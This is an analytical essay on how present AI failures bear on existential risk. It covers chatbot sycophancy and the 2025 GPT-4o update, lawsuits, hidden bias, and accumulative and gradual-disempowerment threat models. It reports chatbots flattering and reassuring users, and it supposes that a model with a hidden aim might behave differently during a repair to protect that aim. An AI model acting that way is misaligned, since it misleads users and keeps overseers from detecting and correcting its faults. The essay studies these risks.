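Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them. The rating is a proxy for helpfulness, much as cost was a proxy for medical need. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants, and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

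In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. The company began withdrawing the update within days. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but automated evaluations and trials with users looked good, and OpenAI trusted those. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy.

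Families have sued chatbot companies over more serious harms. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times.

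A lawsuit gives one side's account, and a settlement does not prove that account true. Chat records can establish what a chatbot wrote, but not that the person would have lived if it had written something else, since many people who talk to a chatbot about suicide were already in danger. Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions developed or deepened during long conversations with chatbots, but a few cases cannot show how often a chatbot causes a delusion, makes one worse or merely becomes part of it.

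OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, those shares would be roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures don't measure how many of these people ChatGPT harms or helps.

A better study would compare similar users who happened to get a more or less sycophantic version of the same model. Companies often test updates by giving them to a random group of users, so they may already have some of the data. If the users with the more sycophantic version later showed more signs of delusion or crisis, that would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed.

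For now, the firm findings are that training on approval can make a chatbot sycophantic and that a company can miss this before release. Both can happen without the chatbot having any aim to harm people. A sycophantic chatbot could be less of a threat to human control in one respect, because it gives in to people too readily. But it would be a poor source of warnings, since it would tend to reassure users who wanted to hear that everything was fine.

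### From bias to misalignment

These cases are strong evidence that developers choose bad proxies, that training can leave faults where nobody looks, and that faults can go unnoticed in systems that millions of people use. Someone who doubted any of this should take the argument for AI risk more seriously.

Cases of bias and harm to individuals are much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe than about how AI fails, because we would expect them whether or not a catastrophe is coming. AI learns from human writing that contains prejudice, developers use convenient proxies for what they want to measure, and companies release products with undiscovered faults. Suppose someone thinks there was a 99% chance of seeing such failures by now if a catastrophe is coming, and a 95% chance if it isn't. Seeing them should raise that person's estimate of catastrophe from 10% to only about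 10.4%.

The failures can change the estimate slightly more if they help answer a narrower question, such as whether training usually removes a fault or only hides it from the usual tests. Suppose a reader agrees with Ord that there is a 50% chance of advanced AI this century. She puts the chance of losing control of it at 25% if training usually hides faults and 15% if it usually removes them, and considers the two equally likely. Her overall estimate is then 10%, the same as Ord's. If the findings on hidden bias are twice as likely when training usually hides faults as when it usually removes them, she should raise the chance that it usually hides them from 50% to 67%, and her overall estimate to 10.8%.

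Arguing from bias to loss of control requires two further claims, and research on bias supports neither. The first is that AI systems will seek power. A biased score does not help the system that produces it to acquire anything or avoid shutdown. Emergent misalignment is more relevant here, because it involves a model behaving badly in ways unrelated to its training task. The second claim is that faults get worse as systems become more capable, and studies of hidden bias have had conflicting results on this.

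Racial prejudice is a human trait, so bias in models also fits Barnett and colleagues' view that models have human drives rather than alien ones. This view is only partly reassuring, because human drives include the desire for power.

Bias can also be corrected after it does harm, which may not be true of the failures people fear most. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare thousands of patients, and the manufacturer could correct the algorithm after it had made mistakes. If one mistake could permanently end human control, nobody could collect a large sample of such mistakes and then fix the cause. The record of bias therefore lowers the risk only from failures that leave people time to repair the system.

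A company may tolerate a bias that does it little harm and still work hard to prevent a failure that would destroy it. The persistence of bias is therefore stronger evidence about problems developers neglect than about problems they are determined to solve. How small harms might accumulate, and whether attention to extinction distracts from them, are separate questions.

### A repair that would lower the estimate

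These failures barely raise the estimate, so it should barely fall if one of them disappears from an ordinary test. A good score could mean that developers removed the fault or that they trained the model to pass. GPT-3.5's favourable answers to questions about African Americans are an example of such training.

A more demanding experiment could tell the two apart. Researchers could take a bias that remains after ordinary training, such as dialect prejudice, and remove its sources from the training data and from the models that score answers. They would then test the new model on tasks not used in the repair, such as ranking applicants side by side, judging imaginary defendants and reading dialects not previously tested.

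They would also need to look inside the model. If they had identified the internal pattern that linked the dialect to judgements about the writer, they could check whether it was gone or whether another part of the model was merely suppressing it. They could also train the repaired model on a few prejudiced examples. If the prejudice came back much faster than it appeared in a model that had never had it, the repair had probably only hidden it.

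The last stage would be to use the same method on several stronger successors. Success would be evidence that people can find the cause of a hidden fault, remove it and confirm that it is gone, even as models improve. It would count against Carlsmith's premise that safe systems are much harder to build than risky ones. A reader who thought success was twice as likely if that premise is false as if it is true would lower the probability of the premise from 40% to 25%, and Carlsmith's original total from 5.1% to about 3.2%.

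That may be generous, because prejudice is easier to correct than a hidden aim. A model with a hidden aim might behave differently during the repair to protect that aim, which a merely biased model would have no reason to do. The result would be more convincing if researchers achieved it with a planted fault they had to find for themselves.

Earlier detection would help too, and parts of it are already possible. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that used data on only 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of several possible targets for a health-care algorithm, including total cost and number of chronic conditions. Developers could run a check like this before a hospital used the algorithm. Someone who expects people to notice problems too late would have good reason to lower their estimate if independent auditors regularly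 found, before release, serious faults of kinds they had not been told to look for.

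## Whether many smaller harms could add up to an existential one

Some researchers argue that harms such as biased scores and flattering chatbots, none of which could end human control of the future alone, could do so together because each one leaves society less able to cope with the next. If they are right, AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any system trying to take power.

### Sudden takeover and slow collapse

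*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which one extremely powerful system causes a sudden disaster, from accumulative risk, in which many ordinary AI systems cause smaller disruptions over years. These disruptions weaken the economy, politics and public trust until a shock that society would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Ord defines a catastrophe as a single decisive event, so his 10% estimate for AI probably leaves out most accumulative risk.

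Kasirzadeh describes familiar harms. Personalised propaganda and faked videos make it hard for people to agree on facts. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and AI helps small laboratories make pathogens. Governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Automation removes jobs faster than workers can retrain, while wealth concentrates in a few companies. Constant monitoring discourages people from speaking out.

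Each of these harms also damages something people need in an emergency. After a large blackout, for example, engineers need working communications, the government needs money for repairs, and the public has to trust official instructions.

Her "perfect storm" scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and years of disinformation keep people from cooperating to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make worse mistakes as conditions change. Countries busy with their own crises cannot coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

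The figures for 2040 are part of the story, not forecasts, but some of its ingredients already exist. Kasirzadeh cites a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece, research on using drug-discovery software to design compounds like the nerve agent VX, and studies of how one failure spreads through a power grid. The idea that such harms would grow this large, strike together and do permanent damage is conjecture. After the major blackouts of 2003, engineers restored power within days. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to build models of these feedback effects and check them against history.

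Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast institutions recover. Suppose each disruption destroys 10 percentage points of an institution's capacity, and the institution repairs a fraction r of its total damage before the next disruption. The damage then levels off at

10/r percentage points.

If each disruption removes 10% of an institution's original capacity, an institution that repairs half of its accumulated damage before the next disruption never loses more than 20%, however many disruptions there are. One that repairs only a tenth has lost about 65% after ten disruptions and keeps getting closer to total failure. Nobody has measured this repair rate for a parliament or a health service. An accumulative catastrophe requires slow repair as well as a steady supply of harms, so anyone who expects one needs a reason to think that repair will be slow.

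### Harms that make one another worse

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe through a polycrisis, a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. His argument has three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, the harms will make one another much worse, and the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He wants to show only that this is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong.

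The claim that AI will cause several harms has the most evidence behind it. In February 2025, Bales judged that language models' hacking skills were still rudimentary, but the break-ins of 2026 have since strengthened his case that AI will cause such harms. Other harms are less certain. He notes that disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on election results by early 2025, and that new kinds of work may replace the jobs AI removes.

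To support the claim about interaction, he describes four ways in which AI could weaken society's ability to respond to any problem:

- Unemployment and inequality could produce ambitious people who feel shut out of power and try to overthrow those who hold it.
- Frequent emergencies could use up money, staff and patience, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich and powerful people could buy protection from the damage, and would then have less reason to stop it.
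- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

Historians and economists have studied how inequality leads to unrest, and hospitals ran short of capacity during the pandemic. But AI did not cause the harms in these cases, and nobody has measured how strongly AI's harms reinforce one another.

The risk of many crises at once depends heavily on how much one crisis raises the chance of another. Suppose each of five vital institutions has a 10% chance of being in crisis at any given time. If the crises are independent, the probability that all five coincide is 1 in 100,000. If a crisis in the first institution instead gives the second a 50% chance of crisis, the second does the same to the third, and so on, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6%. That is 625 times as high, even though the first institution is no more fragile than before.

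Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could end in catastrophe, but he calls any argument for this claim speculative. A few states, companies or people could gain so much power that nobody could take it back, especially if they had autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. Organisations could hand most decisions to AI to avoid falling behind, leaving the world to systems that pursue proxies such as economic output. Or a misaligned AI could seize power more easily, because a divided and exhausted society would be worse at noticing and resisting it.

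Smaller harms that weaken society could also raise estimates of risks other than slow collapse. If a weakened society raised the chance that serious harm grows into permanent disempowerment from Carlsmith's 40% to 50%, his original total estimate would rise from 5.1% to 6.4%.

### How today's AI could worsen other dangers

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) ask how existing AI could affect dangers that people already face. They use Ord's idea of a risk factor, which may be unable to cause an existential catastrophe directly but makes one more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

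| Path to catastrophe | What they document | What they conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Countries race to build AI | American officials describe Chinese AI as a threat to US power | The race leads to neglected safety or a nuclear or biological war |
| Social media spreads falsehoods | Conspiracy theories about vaccines circulated widely during Covid | People fail to cooperate against a much worse danger |
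| Governments use AI to watch citizens | Such surveillance has spread in democracies as well as autocracies | A repressive regime becomes permanent |
| Malicious people use AI in biology | AI can predict the structure of proteins | Someone uses similar tools to make a pathogen that threatens humanity |
| Training AI uses energy | Training one language model released an estimated 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide | AI makes a climate catastrophe noticeably more likely |

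Of these harms, carbon emissions from training AI have the clearest figure but one of the weakest links to existential catastrophe. The world emits tens of billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so even thousands of training runs of that size would make little difference. Training runs have grown a great deal since then, but a higher emissions figure would still not show that they bring an existential catastrophe closer.

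The links that could matter most have no numerical estimates. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suspect that AI's effect on relations between states is especially important, because it feeds into five of the six sources of risk they consider. They call such comparisons speculative at best, since a single strong path could matter more than five weak ones.

### Unfairness that feeds on itself

*Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) describes how a biased system's decisions affect people's lives, and how what happens to those people becomes training data for the next system. For example, a court that relies on a biased program may give one group longer sentences. Members of that group then find it harder to rebuild their lives after prison, more of them reoffend, and the next program learns to rate the group as more dangerous.

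Bohdal and colleagues compare this to compound interest. In the simplest version,

bias after t rounds of retraining = starting bias × βᵗ

where β is the factor by which bias changes in each round. If β is 1.1, the bias is 2.6 times as large after ten rounds. If β is 0.9, only about a third of it remains.

Researchers have found that models can amplify the bias in their training data, so a β above one is realistic for a single round. Nobody has shown that β stays above one over repeated rounds, and Bohdal and colleagues call for research on this. People can also intervene between rounds, as the manufacturer of the health-care algorithm did.

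The rest of the argument is that people may protest when biased systems shut them out of jobs, loans and medical care, and that the protests could turn violent if institutions cannot withdraw the systems because they depend on them too heavily. Bohdal and colleagues cite an investigation of mortgage software, which found that applicants of colour were 40–80% more likely to be refused than White applicants. As an example of hardship leading to violence, they cite Syria, where a severe drought is thought to have contributed to the 2011 uprising and the long civil war that followed.

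Syria is evidence that several strains together can help push a country into civil war. But biased AI was not one of those strains, and even that war did not threaten humanity's survival. The idea that unfair AI could help start civil wars in enough countries to endanger civilisation is conjecture. Bohdal and colleagues themselves think people can avoid the severe risks with care and much more research.

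### Losing influence without a collapse

A society could also keep working while people lose control of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that step-by-step progress in AI could erode human influence over the main systems of society, even without hostile AI or a single breakthrough. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a practical reason to listen to them. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the revenue, that reason would weaken, even if everyone could still vote.

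*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic version of this process, in which AI becomes capable, companies use it widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The last step is not inevitable, because automation could make goods cheaper and governments could share the proceeds. But people who lived on these payments would depend on whoever controlled the money.

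*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a scenario in which nearly everyone is better off at first. Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, and those that insist on human workers go out of business. Automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing trade increasingly with each other, until they no longer need people as workers or customers. By the time these companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down safely.

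Critch and Russell's real example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes. Nobody intended the crash, no single program was responsible for it, and people then reversed the damage. It is good evidence that automated systems can jointly cause harm, but no evidence that the harm would be permanent. The pressure to automate is also real, but it is conjecture that people would keep giving in to it after they saw where it led, and could not later win back what they had lost.

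### Would societies absorb or repair the damage?

Slavery and colonial rule lasted for generations, and many of the societies that practised them did not collapse. When earlier civilisations did fall, humanity survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than those civilisations, and points out that Covid spread from one region to disrupt economies and supply chains everywhere. But the same connections carried vaccines, money and scientific knowledge. Her reply makes a worldwide disaster more plausible, but it gives much less reason to think it would be permanent.

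Some societies have oppressed people for centuries without falling apart, and a regime with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons might last even longer. This history should lower the estimated risk of an unrecoverable collapse, but it might slightly raise that of a permanent dictatorship.

Harms can also prompt people to make repairs. Bales accepts that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, and that a polycrisis might make people warier of an AI takeover. He doubts that they would be better off overall, because the same crises would weaken their ability to act on what they had learned. His argument is strongest for a society already badly damaged. Before that point, people often fix problems. For example, the health-care algorithm got a better target, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face.

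Those two problems were easy to recognise once someone had found them, and a single company could fix each one. A slow loss of trust or influence has no obvious culprit or single date, so it is less likely to prompt an investigation. The record of repairs should therefore lower the estimate more for harms like cyberattacks than for gradual disempowerment.

### When is it an AI catastrophe?

If AI-generated propaganda inflamed a dispute that ended in nuclear war, many people would call the result a nuclear catastrophe. Bales's definition could still include such cases, because he does not require that the interaction between AI's harms made the difference between catastrophe and survival, though he says one could add that condition. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen avoid this classification problem by treating AI as something that raises the probability of other catastrophes.

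For an estimate, the useful quantity is the difference AI makes:

AI's contribution = total existential risk with AI − total existential risk without it

Suppose Ord's figures for other dangers exclude AI's effect on them. If AI raised the risk from engineered pandemics by half, from 1 in 30 to 1 in 20, it would add about 1.7 percentage points to the total. Raising the risk from nuclear war by half, from 1 in 1,000, would add only 0.05 points. An estimate can include the extra pandemic risk under either AI or pandemics, but should count it only once. It should also subtract any risk that AI removes, such as by speeding up vaccine development.

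### What a plateau would leave

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen write about AI that already existed, as do Bohdal and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh's scenario needs no superhuman system. Proof that AI had stopped improving would therefore not rule out an accumulative catastrophe. In the earlier calculation, certainty that current methods had stalled lowered Ord's estimate from 10% to 3.3%, but that estimate covered only the loss of control over advanced AI. Any accumulative risk would have to be added to the 3.3%.

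A plateau in AI progress would still lower the risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and Bales openly states a similar assumption. AI that cannot do most jobs cannot displace most workers, and a society in serious trouble might stop paying for the chips and power stations that further progress requires. If someone puts accumulative risk at 2% and thinks three quarters of it depends on AI better than today's, a permanent plateau would lower their estimate to 0.5%.

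Researchers could study whether regions hit by one AI-related harm, such as a wave of fraud or sudden job losses, become more likely to suffer others, such as political violence or failing public services. If harms turned out to be nearly independent, the remaining figure would fall, because the chance of five institutions failing together would be much closer to 1 in 100,000 than to 0.6%.

After an AI failure disrupts a hospital, a market or an election, researchers can also measure how long the institution takes to recover, and whether it takes longer after the second and third disruptions than after the first. Recovering faster each time would be evidence that the harms are not accumulating, while slower recovery would be an early warning, even if no single disruption looked serious.

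Human control is harder to measure, but some tests are possible. A government department could switch off its AI systems for a week each year and see whether staff can still do the work. Auditors could count how often officials overrule an AI system's advice, and how often they are right to. They could also check whether regulators, courts and voters can still get a harmful system withdrawn once many people rely on it.

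Suppose AI use grew greatly for ten years and human control did not decline by any of these measures. If that record were twice as likely in a world not headed for an accumulative catastrophe as in one that is, it would lower an estimate of 2% to about 1%. The same record would be weak evidence if AI use had hardly grown.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some people concerned about AI's present harms want others to talk less about extinction. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal Nature urging people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for showing that commercial face-analysis software worked worst on darker-skinned women, has argued that attention and money should go to the people AI already harms.

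Jecker and colleagues also argue in *AI and the falling sky* that dramatic warnings divert attention from present harms and from the question of who will benefit from AI. They worry about conflicts of interest when technology leaders dominate the public debate. Still, they propose taking existential risk seriously alongside other urgent problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make the public less worried about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Different groups saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and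 Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, and headlines about catastrophe did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people can only worry so much, so that reading about extinction makes them less worried about discrimination.

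It is weaker evidence about newspapers, parliaments and research funders. A committee that devotes its only hearing of the year to extinction has no hearing left for software used in hiring, even if every member worries about both. Researchers could test for this kind of distraction by comparing news coverage, hearings and grants before and after the 2023 warnings.

Warnings about extinction could take attention away from present harms whether the risk was one in a million or one in three, so evidence on whether they do would concern priorities and would not change the probability of a catastrophe. Conflicts of interest are a reason to give less weight to a company leader's personal estimate, but they do not affect the result of an experiment that others can repeat.

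If Kasirzadeh is right, neglecting AI's present harms makes a later collapse more likely, so people who mainly fear extinction also have a reason to want those harms repaired.
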